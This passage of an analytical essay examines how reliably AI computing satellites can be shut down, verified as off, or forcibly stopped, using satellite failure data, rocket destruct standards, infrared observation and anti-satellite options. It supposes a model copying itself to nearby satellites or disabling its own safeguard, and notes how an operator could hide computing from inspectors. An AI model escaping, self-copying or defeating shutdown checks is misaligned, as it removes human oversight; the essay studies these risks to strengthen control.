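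A derelict satellite would first be a hazard to the satellites nearest it, which would be about four kilometres away in the sun-synchronous rings of SpaceX's example layout. In average conditions, a tumbling AI satellite at an altitude of 700 kilometres would at first sink eight or nine metres a day. Because lower orbits are faster, it would gain on the satellite ahead and pass about 22 metres below it in less than three days. In roughly the first eight days, it would pass within 70 metres (about its own width) of around ten others.

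These encounters would be slow, at a few centimetres per second, and the working satellites would have days of warning to move aside. SpaceX already moves its satellites automatically to avoid collisions, so a single derelict should be manageable. If a shared fault disabled hundreds of satellites in the same ring, the working satellites would have to dodge in both directions at once, and the disabled ones could not avoid each other.

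If 10,000 satellites failed disposal, only some would carry computers that nobody can stop. A satellite with a broken thruster may still obey an off command, and one whose power system has died can't run its chips. The dangerous satellites are those that no longer respond to commands but still have power, as happened with Galaxy 15 in 2010. Neither ESA's statistics nor SpaceX's count of inactive satellites counts them separately. The FCC could begin to collect this data by requiring Starmind's twice-yearly reports to list every satellite that stopped responding, including those that have since burned up, with its altitude, its age and the last reading of the current to its chips.

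## How reliable a shutdown can be shown to be

Nobody can promise that a shutdown will always work, so a useful guarantee has to include a number. An operator might state that 99.9 per cent of its satellites will stop computing within ten minutes of an order, and say how sure it is of that figure. The shutdown could fall short of that figure if some satellites had already stopped taking commands, or if switches on healthy satellites failed when finally used.

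### How often satellites fail

Castet and Saleh (2009), in *Satellite and satellite subsystems reliability*, studied 1,584 satellites launched between January 1990 and October 2008. Most of them were still working when the study ended, or had retired in working order, so nobody knows when they would have failed. The standard way to handle such incomplete records is the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share of satellites that survive to time t:

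S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ).

For each period up to t, nᵢ is the number of satellites under observation at the start and dᵢ is the number that fail. Suppose 100 satellites launch and two fail in the first year. Another 40 have not yet reached their second year, so 58 start it, and one of those fails. The estimate is 98/100 × 57/58, or 96.3 per cent. Counting three failures among 100 would give 97 per cent, which is too high because it treats the 40 newer satellites as if they had survived the second year.

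Castet and Saleh's results imply that about 3 per cent of satellites failed in their first year and about 9 per cent within fifteen. The equipment for telemetry and commands was among the main causes. A newer analysis, *Statistical Reliability Estimation of Earth-Orbiting Satellites Operating from 1991 to 2020* (2025), also finds that a Weibull curve describes the failures best. The formula is

R(t) = exp[−(t/θ)^β],

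where R is the share still working, θ sets the timescale and β sets the shape. Castet and Saleh's β was below 1, which means that a satellite is most likely to fail when it is new. SpaceX's plan to check each Starmind satellite at a low altitude before raising it makes sense for this reason.

Small satellites have a worse record. Surveys of early CubeSats, which are built from standard ten-centimetre cubes, found that roughly a fifth never made contact after launch. Students built many of these satellites, so the figure is a poor guide to a company's satellites. But Xu, Brito and colleagues find that the communication system contributes more to small-satellite failures than any other part. They advise designers to pay more attention to missing signals and to software problems that break the connection.

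The condition that matters most for a shutdown is a satellite with power but no working command link, and none of these failure rates measures it. They include satellites that have died completely and so can't run their chips. *Beyond reliability, multi-state failure analysis of satellite subsystems* (Castet and Saleh, 2010) came closer by including partial failures, which would include a satellite that has lost only its receivers.

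If 3 per cent of a fleet of 100,000 satellites failed in their first year, and one failure in ten left the chips powered but out of reach, 300 satellites would be in that state. The one in ten is a guess, so the 300 is only a rough estimate. Without a dead-man switch, many of the 300 could still be computing at the end of the year. With a 24-hour licence, each would stop within a day of losing contact, and on average fewer than one unreachable satellite would be computing at any moment.

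### Envisat

A satellite can also fail without warning. On 8 April 2012, ESA lost contact with Envisat, an Earth-observation satellite of about eight tonnes that had completed ten years in orbit a few weeks earlier. ESA (2012) reported that the satellite had shown no signs of degradation beforehand. Engineers sent commands continuously from a wide network of ground stations for a month, but it never responded.

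ESA had two main theories about why the satellite stopped responding. The power regulator might have failed, which would have blocked both telemetry and commands. Or a short circuit might have triggered safe mode, and a second fault might have interrupted the switch to that mode, leaving the satellite in an "intermediate and unknown condition". FlightGlobal reported that engineers could correct neither problem from the ground.

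If ESA had tested Envisat's command link on 7 April, the day before contact was lost, the test would almost certainly have succeeded. A successful test shows that a satellite is healthy that day, but how well it predicts the next day depends on how often healthy satellites fail suddenly. Age probably contributed to Envisat's failure, since it had worked for twice its planned life and ESA called it "well overdue for retirement".

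The regulator theory also suggests that an AI satellite's chips should turn off whenever its receivers lose power. A second receiver is no help if both get their power from a regulator that has failed, and the chips might have a separate supply and keep running. A designer could prevent this with a relay that needs power from the receivers' supply to stay closed. Such a relay would use a little power all the time, and a brief dip in the supply could stop paid work, but the satellite would fail more safely.

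### The standard for destroying a stray rocket

The strictest existing standard for a remote off command probably comes from rocketry. If a rocket strays towards people, a flight termination system cuts its engines or blows it apart. For the most dangerous flights it licenses, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires a design reliability of 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence for the equipment on the rocket, and the same for any equipment on the ground (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). If both only just meet this standard, the whole system works about 99.8 per cent of the time.

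The figure is well established. An older rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) set the same figure, and the FAA (2026) announced in March that all launch licensing would now follow the newer rule.

Less dangerous flights can use a less reliable system. Guidance in the Federal Register (2025) bases the choice on conditional expected casualties, the average number of people a particular failure would kill or injure if it happened. A rocket needs the 0.999 system if that number is above 0.01. If the number is between 0.001 and 0.01, the system only has to meet general rules for safety-critical equipment, which set no reliability figure. Regulators could likewise demand more proof for a fleet of AI satellites that runs the most capable models than for one that sorts photographs.

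Nobody blows up thousands of rockets to demonstrate 0.999. Companies calculate the figure from the design and support it with tests. The older rule spelled out what the calculation had to include:

- a search for single failure points, where one broken part would stop the system from working;
- a search for sneak circuits, which are unintended electrical paths that can set off a function or block it even though no part has broken;
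- a statistically valid model of the whole system.

The current rule requires a diagram of how all the parts connect and three kinds of test. Qualification tests push sample equipment beyond the conditions expected in flight, acceptance tests check the units that will fly, and preflight tests check those units again before launch. People outside the group that developed safety-critical software must do some of its testing.

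Two complete sets of equipment can together meet a reliability standard that neither could meet alone, so builders commonly fit two, each with its own battery and explosive charge. If each set works 97 per cent of the time and their failures are unrelated, both fail 0.03 × 0.03 of the time, or about once in 1,100.

The standard is hard to apply to satellites because a flight termination system only has to work for some minutes, soon after technicians have checked it. The switch on an AI satellite may have to work after five years of radiation and repeated heating and cooling, with no technician nearby.

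Companies and the FAA disagree about how much a backup safeguard should count in a safety assessment. The *Launch and Reentry License Requirements Improvement Aerospace Rulemaking Committee Recommendation Report* (2026), written by an FAA committee from industry and government, objects that applicants must rate the danger of a software fault as if its safeguards did not exist, which it calls assessing "a risk that does not exist". The objection is reasonable for a rocket, because its software does not search for ways to disable a separate destruct system. The FAA's approach is better for a capable AI model, because the software might disable the safeguard as well.

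### Starship's late break-up

A flight termination system was tested during a real failure on 20 April 2023, when SpaceX first launched Starship on top of its booster. Leaking propellant caught fire in the booster, and the fires eventually cut the connection to the main flight computer. SpaceX lost contact with most of the engines and then lost control of the rocket, according to its account in Spaceflight Now's *FAA concludes Starship mishap investigation, 63 corrective actions needed before second flight*.

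Starship's autonomous safety system, which decides by itself when to destroy the rocket, then issued the destruct command. The FAA (2023) recorded "an unexpected delay" before Starship broke up. Elon Musk said the rocket took nearly a minute to break up, much longer than expected (Fortune, 2023). SpaceX's investigation listed 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the safety system, and the company said it had upgraded the system.

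The safety system issued its command even though fire had cut off the main computer, so the flight is good evidence for keeping a shutdown path separate from everything else. The delay came after the command, so the flight would count as a success if we recorded only whether the command was issued, or only whether the rocket was eventually destroyed.

A reliability figure for shutting down AI chips needs a time limit, and a shutdown should count as successful only if the current to the chips drops within that limit. A model might need only 80 seconds to copy itself to a neighbouring satellite, so an off command that was supposed to work in 30 seconds but took 90 would be too late.

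### Three thousand tests without a failure

Suppose an engineer wants to prove 0.999 by trials alone. If the true reliability were exactly 0.999, the chance of n successes in a row would be 0.999ⁿ. To have 95 per cent confidence that the system is at least that good, the engineer needs enough successes to make this chance 5 per cent or less:

n = ln(0.05)/ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2.

That means 2,995 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the engineer needs about 4,740 in total. The table gives the numbers for other targets.

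| Reliability to prove | Tests needed, with no failures | Satellites still computing, out of 100,000, if reliability is exactly this |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 29 | 10,000 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 1,000 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 100 |
| 0.9999 | 29,956 | 10 |
| 0.999999 | 2,995,731 | 0.1 on average |

Redundancy greatly reduces the number of tests needed. With two identical sets of equipment whose failures are unrelated, each needs a reliability of only about 0.968, which 94 successful tests would prove. But omitting the other 2,900 or so tests depends on the assumption that the two sets never fail for the same reason, which the 94 tests do not check.

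Rockets don't fly often enough for flight history alone to show a very low failure rate. The FAA lets a company rely on flight history instead of a termination system, and compares that history with the fatal accident rate of civil aircraft. The Rulemaking Committee calculates that showing a failure rate of 8 in a million, with only 50 per cent confidence, would take 87,000 flights without a failure. The FAA had licensed just over 900 launches and 54 reentries, so the committee expects that many flights to take thousands of years. Reaching 95 per cent confidence would take about 374,000 flights without a failure.

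A large satellite fleet is much easier to test, because an operator can turn chips off and on again. Switching off 2,995 satellites for ten minutes each would lose about 500 hours of computing in total. Doing this every month in a fleet of 100,000 would use less than 0.001 per cent of the fleet's time. The operator should choose the satellites at random and test each one once, because testing one satellite 2,995 times would reveal very little about the relays in the other 99,999.

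Any satellite that doesn't answer has to count as a failure. An operator who removed unresponsive satellites from the list before choosing the sample would leave out the satellites that the test is meant to find.

Even a good sample shows reliability only under the conditions of the test. On an ordinary day the lasers work, the satellites point the right way and nothing prompts the software to interfere. Galaxy 15 would have passed a test under ordinary conditions at any time before it stopped responding in April 2010. To measure reliability in emergencies, an operator has to recreate some of their conditions, for example by turning off the lasers and using only the backup radio, or by letting a satellite tumble. Each condition needs its own set of tests. No drill can settle how an AI system would behave in a real emergency, so the shutdown path still has to be one that the payload can't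 interfere with.

### Switches that work only once

Some shutdown methods work only once, such as a fuse that permanently cuts the chips' power, an explosive cable cutter, a valve that empties a tank, or a burn that brings the satellite down. A full test would use them up, so engineers test a sample of devices from the same production batch and assume that the rest are similar. They can also check parts of the mechanism without firing it. A weak current can show that the wiring to a fuse is intact, but not that the fuse will blow.

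Fuses are cheap enough that engineers can destroy thousands of them in ground tests. If they test 2,995 fuses from a batch made for 100,000 satellites and all of them work, they can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 100 in the batch are bad. But these tests use new fuses, and the operator needs to know whether fuses still work after years in orbit.

Retiring satellites could fill this gap at almost no cost. A satellite at the end of its life no longer needs its chips, so the operator can blow the fuse and watch the current fall before lowering the orbit. If 100,000 satellites last five years each, about 55 retire every day, and in less than two months the operator would have 2,995 results from old equipment in real operating conditions. The one serious drawback is that the fleet would run for several years before many satellites were old enough to retire. Until then, the operator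 could sacrifice a few dozen young ones for testing. Twenty-nine successes would demonstrate a reliability of only 0.9, but the tests would probably reveal a serious design flaw if there were one.

No sample can show that every unit works. If one fuse among 100,000 is bad, a sample of 1,000 has a 1 per cent chance of including it. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding it, an engineer would have to blow 95,000 fuses, leaving only 5,000 intact.

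Test results from a sample may also stop being a reliable guide when the fleet changes after the test. A new supplier, a different batch or a software update can introduce a fault that none of the tested units had. Even after testing one version thoroughly, an operator should update a small group of satellites first, repeat the tests on them, and only then update the rest.

### When failures are shared

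Suppose an AI satellite has three ways to stop its chips: a command by laser, a command by radio and a licence that runs out. If each fails 1 per cent of the time and the failures are unrelated, all three fail together once in a million times. Now suppose that 5 per cent of each path's failures come from a cause that defeats all three. Reliability engineers use a simple formula for this, called the beta-factor model:

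P = βp + [(1 − β)p]³,

where p is the chance that one path fails and β is the shared fraction. With p at 0.01 and β at 0.05, P is 0.0005 + 0.00000086, or about 1 in 2,000. A small shared fraction has made the system 500 times less reliable.

| Design, with each path failing 1 per cent of the time | Chance that all paths fail |
|---|---|
| Three paths, no shared failures | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three paths, 5 per cent shared | 1 in 2,000 |
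| Four paths, 5 per cent shared | 1 in 2,000 |
| Three paths, 1 per cent shared | 1 in 9,900 |
| Two paths, 1 per cent shared | 1 in 5,000 |

A fourth path adds almost no reliability, and two paths with little in common are more reliable than four that share more. The 5 per cent figure is an assumption. Analysts of industrial safety systems often use values between 1 and 10 per cent, but nobody has enough data on AI satellites to know the right value.

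Satellites can also fail together because of a shared flaw, and the average number of failures doesn't show this risk. If each satellite in a fleet of 100,000 has an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of ignoring a shutdown, about 50 will ignore it, and the operator can plan for that. If instead there is a 1 in 2,000 chance that a shared flaw makes every satellite ignore the shutdown, the average is still 50, but the actual number will be either none or all 100,000.

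Starlink has had two different kinds of shared failure. On 3 February 2022 SpaceX launched 49 satellites and soon lost 38 of them. If each had independently faced a one in ten chance of failing, the odds of losing so many would be about 1 in 10²⁸, so the failures were clearly not independent. *Space Weather Environment During the SpaceX Starlink Satellite Loss in February 2022* (2022), which drew on US government forecasters and SpaceX's own team, attributes the loss to a magnetic storm that made the air denser. The National Weather Service explained that drag made the satellites less stable and kept them from climbing.

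The storm was only minor to moderate, and forecasters had issued warnings from 30 January, though none specifically for satellite drag. SpaceX had released the satellites at only about 210 kilometres for its usual low-altitude checks, according to its statement in SpaceRef's *Geomagnetic Storm and Recently Deployed Starlink Satellites* (2022). The low altitude was a precaution against single failures, but it exposed the whole batch to the storm.

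Guarnieri, Tsurutani and colleagues dispute the usual explanation. They point out that American military tracking never picked up 32 of the lost satellites, and argue that no published mechanism explains such a sudden loss. Whatever the cause, 38 satellites of the same design, on the same launch and in the same orbit, failed within days of each other, so for estimating reliability they count as closer to one failure than to 38 independent ones.

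On 24 July 2025 Starlink's network failed for about two and a half hours, although its satellites were working. Starlink then had roughly 8,000 satellites, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX's Starlink Says Network Restored After Outage* (2025), and more than six million customers in roughly 140 countries, according to Pakistan Today's *Elon Musk's Starlink network suffers rare global outage* (2025). Michael Nicolls, a Starlink vice president, blamed "key internal software services that operate the core network". Engadget's *Starlink outage* (2025) noted that this ruled out a fault in the satellites. The network-monitoring company ThousandEyes (2025) saw connections return unevenly, with no regional pattern, which fits a fault in the software that controls the network.

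SpaceX's controllers may have kept their own link to the satellites while customers were cut off. But Starmind is meant to send nearly all its commands through Starlink, and if those commands depended on the same software, a shutdown order that afternoon would have had to go by the backup radio. One such outage a year would block about one in 3,500 orders sent at random times. That alone is more than a quarter of the failure rate the rocket standard allows, which is one in 1,000. Outages and emergencies also aren't independent, because a storm or a cyberattack could cause both an outage and the need for a shutdown.

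A network outage would also delay new licences for a dead-man switch. An outage of two and a half hours would stop no chips by mistake, because a 24-hour licence would still have most of its time left. If the network stayed down for more than a day, all the chips would stop.

### Nearly all of a fleet, or every satellite

Stopping nearly all of a fleet is much easier than stopping every satellite. If each satellite has a 0.999 chance of shutting down and failures are unrelated, about 100 satellites out of 100,000 would keep computing, almost certainly between 70 and 130. The chance that all would stop is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. For a 95 per cent chance of stopping them all, each satellite's chance of failing to shut down could be no more than 1 in 1.95 million. Proving that would take 5.8 million tests without a failure.

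The right target depends on how much harm a few remaining satellites could do.

| Danger | Target | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training a very large model against orders | Nearly all | Training needs thousands of chips in constant contact, and a few scattered satellites can't provide them |
| A company that keeps selling a service after an order to stop | Nearly all | The remaining satellites can serve only a few customers |
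| Large numbers of AI agents attacking computers on the ground | Nearly all, within minutes | The scale of the attack shrinks with the number of chips, and defenders can block the rest more easily |
| A model that helps people make weapons | Every satellite that users can reach | One user's questions need very little computing |
| A model that is trying to copy itself elsewhere | Every satellite that holds a copy, or all their transmitters | One surviving copy can start again |

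Leicht's laboratory on the verge of superintelligence belongs mostly with the first danger while it still needs a huge amount of computing to get there. Once it has a finished model that can act for itself, the last row applies. A one-terabyte model fits in the memory of about 13 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so a satellite with 100 of them could run several copies.

A regulator could combine the two targets by giving each its own deadline. For example, the off command might have to stop 99.9 per cent of the fleet within ten minutes, and expiring licences would have to stop the rest within a day. If the licence check also fails on one satellite in 1,000 and the failures are unrelated, an average of 0.1 satellites would still be computing after a day, and the chance of there being none would be about 90 per cent. But if 5 per cent of the satellites that fail to obey the off command also fail the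 licence check for the same reason, about five would still be running, and the chance of meeting the stricter target of none would be below 1 per cent.

A day is also far too long to wait if one copy of a model is looking for a way to escape. In that case, the operator should turn off the transmitters of any satellite whose chips have not stopped, if the satellite still carries out other commands.

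## Checking and forcing a shutdown from outside

An operator that has sent an off command can check its own telemetry to see whether the chips stopped. A government that suspects the operator of lying, or a rival state that was promised a pause, needs evidence from a source the operator doesn't control. If that evidence shows that the chips are still running, and the operator can't or won't stop them, the only remaining option is to stop them by force.

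### Telemetry, signatures and silence

Telemetry is the easiest evidence to fake, because an operator could edit the readings or replay old ones before passing them on. Readings from a small meter on the chips' power supply would be harder to fake. The government would send the meter a random number, and the meter would return that number with its current reading, signed with a key that the operator doesn't have. The signature would prove that this meter had just made the reading, but an inspector would still have to check the wiring before launch to confirm that all the current goes through the meter.

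Chips could also sign reports of how much work they have done. A chip can't sign reports without power, but if its count survived the loss of power, signed counts from before and after the shutdown would show whether it had worked in between. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that current chips are probably not secure enough to stop owners from tampering with a similar kind of report, one that gives the chip's location.

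Anyone with a good antenna can check whether a satellite has stopped transmitting, and official records are sometimes wrong about this. *Enhanced detection and identification of satellites using an all-sky multi-frequency survey* (2024) reports that prototype stations for the SKA-Low radio telescope in Australia detected transmissions from officially decommissioned satellites, with three examples dating from 1965, 1984 and 2005. But silence is weak evidence of a shutdown, because chips can run without a transmitter and laser beams are too narrow for most outsiders to detect.

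Electronics also leak radio noise. Van Berkel reproduces observations in which LOFAR, a European radio telescope, detected such noise from three Starlink satellites. A computer using 100 kilowatts might leak recognisable noise too, but the observations don't show that this noise would reveal whether its chips were working.

### Following the heat

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. In a vacuum this heat can leave only as infrared radiation, so most designs carry it to radiators. A surface gives off

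P = εAσT⁴,

where A is its area, T is its temperature in kelvin, σ is a constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴) and ε is its emissivity, which is 1 for a perfect radiator. Van Berkel takes ε as 1 and uses a radiator temperature of 370 kelvin, or 97 °C. At that temperature, a 100-kilowatt satellite needs about 94 square metres of radiating surface, counting both sides.

The satellite's 250 square metres of solar panels absorb about 300 kilowatts of sunlight whether or not the chips are running. While the chips are running, 100 kilowatts leave the panels as electricity and the other 200 warm them. If a switch disconnects the chips, nearly all 300 kilowatts warm the panels, and their temperature rises from about 30 °C to about 60 °C, assuming that both faces radiate with an emissivity of 0.85. The radiators cool, perhaps to −80 °C if the only heat reaching them comes from the Earth and a few small units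 on the bus.

The satellite gives off about 300 kilowatts whether its computers are running or shut down, so an observer would learn almost nothing from its total heat and would need to measure which parts are hot. At a wavelength of 10 micrometres, where objects near room temperature emit strongly, the radiators would be more than 30 times fainter at −80 °C, when the computers are off, than at 97 °C, when they are running. Even if heaters kept the radiators at 0 °C to protect the coolant, they would be about four times fainter than when the computers are running.

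These temperatures are calculated, and nobody has published a test of the method on an AI satellite. The closest demonstration is in *Remotely Monitoring the Activity of Satellites from Thermal Infrared Imaging*, by Caddy, Catsamas and colleagues. They searched old images from WISE, a NASA space telescope that surveyed the sky in infrared, and found more than 300 satellites and rocket bodies in or near geostationary orbit. For one communications satellite, they estimated the temperature from its brightness at four wavelengths and compared it with the operator's records. The two agreed within the margin of error, and the estimate was consistent with the satellite's heater being on.

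Caddy and colleagues list onboard computing among the activities that leave a heat signature, but the signature they detected came from a heater. They also fitted a single temperature to the whole satellite, because the errors at longer wavelengths were too large to separate its parts. Without separating the parts, an observer can't tell a hot radiator from a warm panel.

Satellites in low orbit are closer and brighter, but they cross the sky quickly. *A Report to ESO Council on the Impact of Satellite Constellations* (2021) used a rough model to estimate that a large ground telescope could easily detect the infrared glow of a satellite 2,000 kilometres up in a single exposure. In *Detection of Thermal Emission at Millimeter Wavelengths from Low-Earth Orbit Satellites*, Foster, Chokshi and colleagues (2024) detected such heat with the South Pole Telescope, in as little as a few tens of milliseconds.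 They did not distinguish between working satellites, dead ones and debris. At the wavelengths they used, brightness rises only in proportion to temperature. In the example above, the warmer panels would almost offset the cooler radiators, so the satellite's total brightness would change by only a few per cent.

The best time to check whether a satellite's chips are running may be when it enters the Earth's shadow, because its thin panels cool quickly while radiators fed by working chips stay hot. Skinner, Russell and colleagues (2017), in *Broadband Array Spectrograph System (BASS) thermal IR observations*, describe this passage into shadow as especially interesting for infrared observers. Boley, Lawler and Rein (2026), in *Rings in the Sky*, calculate that even in dawn-to-dusk orbits, only satellites above about 1,400 kilometres stay in sunlight all year, and that most of the proposed satellites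 would pass through shadow on every orbit for part of the year. But an operator might pause the chips in shadow to save the batteries, so observers could not tell from cold radiators whether the chips run during the rest of the orbit.

A dishonest operator can't eliminate the heat, but it could make it harder to detect by turning the radiators edge-on to a known telescope or running only some of the chips. The satellite's design could also hide whether the chips are running. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes spreading the chips and radiators across the back of the solar panels to save mass. Each panel would then shed about the same heat from the same place whether its chips were working or not, so infrared observations would provide little evidence of a shutdown.

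Regulators could ask for a more visible sign that the computers are off by having the satellite turn its panels nearly edge-on to the Sun. At 3 degrees from edge-on, panels rated at 100 kilowatts would produce at most about 5 kilowatts, enough for the satellite's basic systems and a few chips. Observers could check the angle from images or reflected sunlight. The operator would have to design the satellite for this, and a pointing error could drain the battery.

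### Sending an inspector

A nearby spacecraft could see much more than a telescope on the ground. At a wavelength of 10 micrometres and a distance of 100 kilometres, a telescope with a 20-centimetre mirror can distinguish details about 6 metres wide. That should be enough to separate the radiators from the panels on one of SpaceX's 70-metre satellites. *Verifying Compliance* (Silverstein, 2023) notes that the company HEO Robotics already uses satellites to photograph other objects in orbit.

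The Japanese company Astroscale has shown that a spacecraft can approach an object closely without any help from it. Its ADRAS-J spacecraft, launched in February 2024, flew around a discarded Japanese rocket stage and came within about 15 metres of it that November. The stage was dead and could not move away, but an operator who objected to an inspection could move a working satellite.

The most detailed plan for inspecting a whole constellation is designed to find nuclear weapons. Huber (2026), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, simulated spacecraft that would fire a weak beam at Starlink satellites and look for neutrons from a hidden warhead. It would take 69 of these spacecraft almost five years to visit all 7,852 satellites, following each from up to 1.76 kilometres away. The plan depends on consent, because a satellite could easily avoid a spacecraft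 that has to stay close to it.

Huber found sun-synchronous satellites particularly hard to inspect. Inspector spacecraft normally save propellant by changing altitude and waiting while the Earth's bulge slowly turns their orbit into line with the next target's. Waiting doesn't help here because all sun-synchronous orbits turn at the same rate. An inspector is mostly confined to one orbital plane as a result, which matters less if that plane contains many targets.

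Starmind's orbits would be very crowded, with satellites only about four kilometres apart in the rings of SpaceX's example layout. An infrared inspector flying 20 kilometres below one of these rings would gain about 190 kilometres on the satellites with each orbit, and would pass all of them in about 16 days. But the operator would know exactly when the inspector was coming and could pause the chips during each visit. Each satellite would be within 100 kilometres of the inspector for about 105 minutes, so the pauses would lose the operator less than 0.5 per cent of its computing time. Preventing this evasion would take about 220 inspectors per ring, spaced so that at least one was always close enough to see each satellite.

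Even perfect infrared images would show only that chips were working. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres on the ground from other data centres. A hot radiator in orbit would look the same whether the chips were being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. Infrared is therefore much better for checking a complete shutdown than a partial one.

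### What force costs

If outside evidence shows that a shutdown has failed, a government has several ways to intervene. The table compares them for one satellite and for the 100,000 that Starmind is due to have by 2035.

| Method | One satellite | 100,000 satellites | Does computing stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut ground and relay links | Hours or days | About the same, if the fleet shares its links | No |
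| Refuse replacement launches | Up to several years | The same | Only as chips and satellites wear out |
| Dock and tow | At least 40 days | About 11,000 servicing craft working for a year | Only on re-entry, unless the craft also cuts off sunlight or power |
| Hit with a missile | Less than a day, and over $10 million | Over $1 trillion | Yes |
| Nuclear explosion | Seconds to months | Several explosions | On many satellites, including other people's |

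Cutting the communication links is the only quick method whose cost doesn't rise with the number of satellites. It protects computers on the ground from an AI system in orbit and stops the operator from selling the system's services. But it also stops the government from sending an off command, so officials should try that first. If the chips need regular licence renewals, cutting the links will eventually stop them too.

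Refusing to launch replacement satellites is a slower way to force a shutdown. Leicht expects launch sites to become one of the main sources of government power over orbital computing, because satellites wear out and companies have to replace them. If a fifth of the satellites reach the end of their lives each year and 9 per cent of the remaining chips fail, about 73 per cent of the computing power is left after a year without replacements. An operator that kept using its old satellites would keep up to 91 per cent. Refusing launches therefore puts useful pressure on a company that wants to stay in business for a decade, but it would be of almost no use in an emergency.

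### Docking and towing

In January 2022, China's Shijian-21 spacecraft docked with a dead Chinese navigation satellite and towed it out of geostationary orbit. Two American servicing craft built by Northrop Grumman had docked with working Intelsat satellites in 2020 and 2021 and taken over their steering. These missions show that one spacecraft can take control of another's movement, though in each case the owner agreed and the target held still or tumbled slowly enough to catch.

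Price is a serious obstacle. In 2020 ESA agreed to pay the Swiss start-up ClearSpace €86 million to remove a single piece of debris. Repeated missions should cost less, but low thrust limits how quickly a craft can move satellites. Suppose a two-tonne servicing craft with half a newton of electric thrust tows a four-tonne AI satellite from 700 kilometres down to 300. The descent takes about 31 days and the climb back about 10, so each craft can remove nine satellites a year at most, before counting the time needed to approach and dock.

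Towing is more realistic for the few satellites that fail than for a whole fleet. Boley and colleagues cite a failure rate of about 1 per cent for Starlink satellites in orbit. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 would have 1,000 failed satellites, which about 110 servicing craft could remove in a year. Many of the failed satellites would not need a visit, because they would have lost power or would soon fall out of orbit by themselves.

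A servicing craft could stop a satellite's computer more quickly by turning the satellite away from the Sun or cutting the cable from its solar panels than by towing it down. During a tow, the chips could keep running for most of the descent, as they could on a satellite that lowered itself. Nobody has used either of the quicker methods on an AI satellite, and a satellite under hostile control could resist the turn with its own thrusters or move away before the craft arrived.

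### Debris from past tests

Huber lists five times a country destroyed a satellite with a weapon launched from the Earth or an aircraft. Each was a test or demonstration against one of the country's own satellites. The table gives approximate altitudes and the number of pieces large enough to track.

| Country and year | Altitude | Tracked pieces |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1985 | 525 km | About 285 |
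| China, 2007 | 865 km | More than 3,500 |
| United States, 2008 | 250 km | About 175 |
| India, 2019 | 280 km | About 130 |
| Russia, 2021 | 480 km | About 1,800 |

Altitude largely determines how long debris stays in orbit. Most of the pieces from the Russian test came down within about two years, while most of those from the Chinese test were still in orbit after fifteen. Starmind's example layout uses altitudes closer to that of the Chinese test.

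Huber counts 44,964 catalogued objects in orbit. If each destroyed satellite produced as many pieces as the Russian one, destroying 25 would double that number. The AI satellites would also be much heavier than most past targets and only a few kilometres from their neighbours, so debris might destroy satellites that nobody had aimed at, including those of other countries. An attacker might welcome some of this damage, but could not choose which satellites the debris stopped or when.

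Missiles would also cost more than their targets. Current versions of the SM-3, the American interceptor used in 2008, cost more than $10 million each. Forethought estimates a cost of $35 billion per gigawatt if launch prices fall to $100 per kilogram, or about $3.5 million for each 100-kilowatt satellite. In its slow scenario, companies launch the equivalent of about 110 such satellites a day in 2031, while the United States has typically bought a few dozen SM-3s a year. Huber even calls large constellations "virtually immune" to attack by missiles of this kind.

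Huber writes that a single nuclear explosion would immediately affect about 20 per cent of the low-orbit region, and that the remaining radiation could damage satellites for months or years. In July 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear bomb 400 kilometres up in a test called Starfish Prime. The explosion damaged at least eight of the 24 satellites that were in orbit or launched in the following weeks. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) reports that the radiation made large parts of space dangerous for spacecraft for five years.

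A nuclear explosion might damage AI satellites more than others, because they may lack radiation-hardened chips, which van Berkel rules out as too expensive and too slow for this use. But it would also damage weather, navigation and communications satellites belonging to countries with no part in the dispute, so it makes sense only if the AI system threatens something even worse.

### Leicht's case for anti-satellite weapons

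Leicht nevertheless thinks governments may need such weapons, mainly as a threat to other countries. He worries that a country could use its orbital computers to start AI systems improving themselves recklessly, and that its rivals would see this as something like the launch of a missile that might be aimed at them. If the computers were in a data centre on the ground, the rivals could threaten to destroy it. If nobody can destroy computers in orbit, rivals can't make that threat, and the country has one less reason to hold back.

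He argues that space favours the attacker, since nobody can hide a satellite or put it in a bunker. This is right about any single satellite. Its orbit is predictable, it can't carry much armour, and an attack would probably kill nobody directly. The Lowy Institute points to drone strikes on data centres on the ground in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, but those buildings had staff inside and people living nearby.

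Leicht also recognises that the advantage shrinks as the fleet grows. He warns that a country with a lead in launches could put up satellites faster than its rivals could build weapons. Debris from an attack could then keep the rivals from launching their own satellites, leaving them to accept the leader's terms.

Leicht answers that a deterrent doesn't have to destroy every satellite. Making an orbit unusable for everyone would hurt the country with the most satellites there, so the threat might hold that country back even if the attacker had only a few hundred missiles. He calls the weapons "imprecise, escalatory, and sometimes suicidal", and recommends them only to people who are convinced that large-scale computing in orbit is coming. He adds that building many of them might make satellites so hard to insure that the industry never develops.

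The Lowy Institute warns of escalation, because a state might take an attack on one orbital data centre as the start of a wider campaign against its satellites, or mistake a malfunction for an attack. The institute wants governments and operators to set up emergency lines of communication before that happens. It also wants them to settle the wartime status of orbital data centres before launch, so that a purely civilian one is not treated like a system that guides weapons.

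The distinction between civilian and military use may be hard to maintain. Starlink began in Ukraine as a civilian service and later carried military communications, and Huber quotes Russia's statement to the United Nations that "quasi-civilian infrastructure may become a legitimate target for retaliation". An AI satellite could answer a student's question and analyse a battlefield image within the same second, and nobody outside could tell which it was doing.

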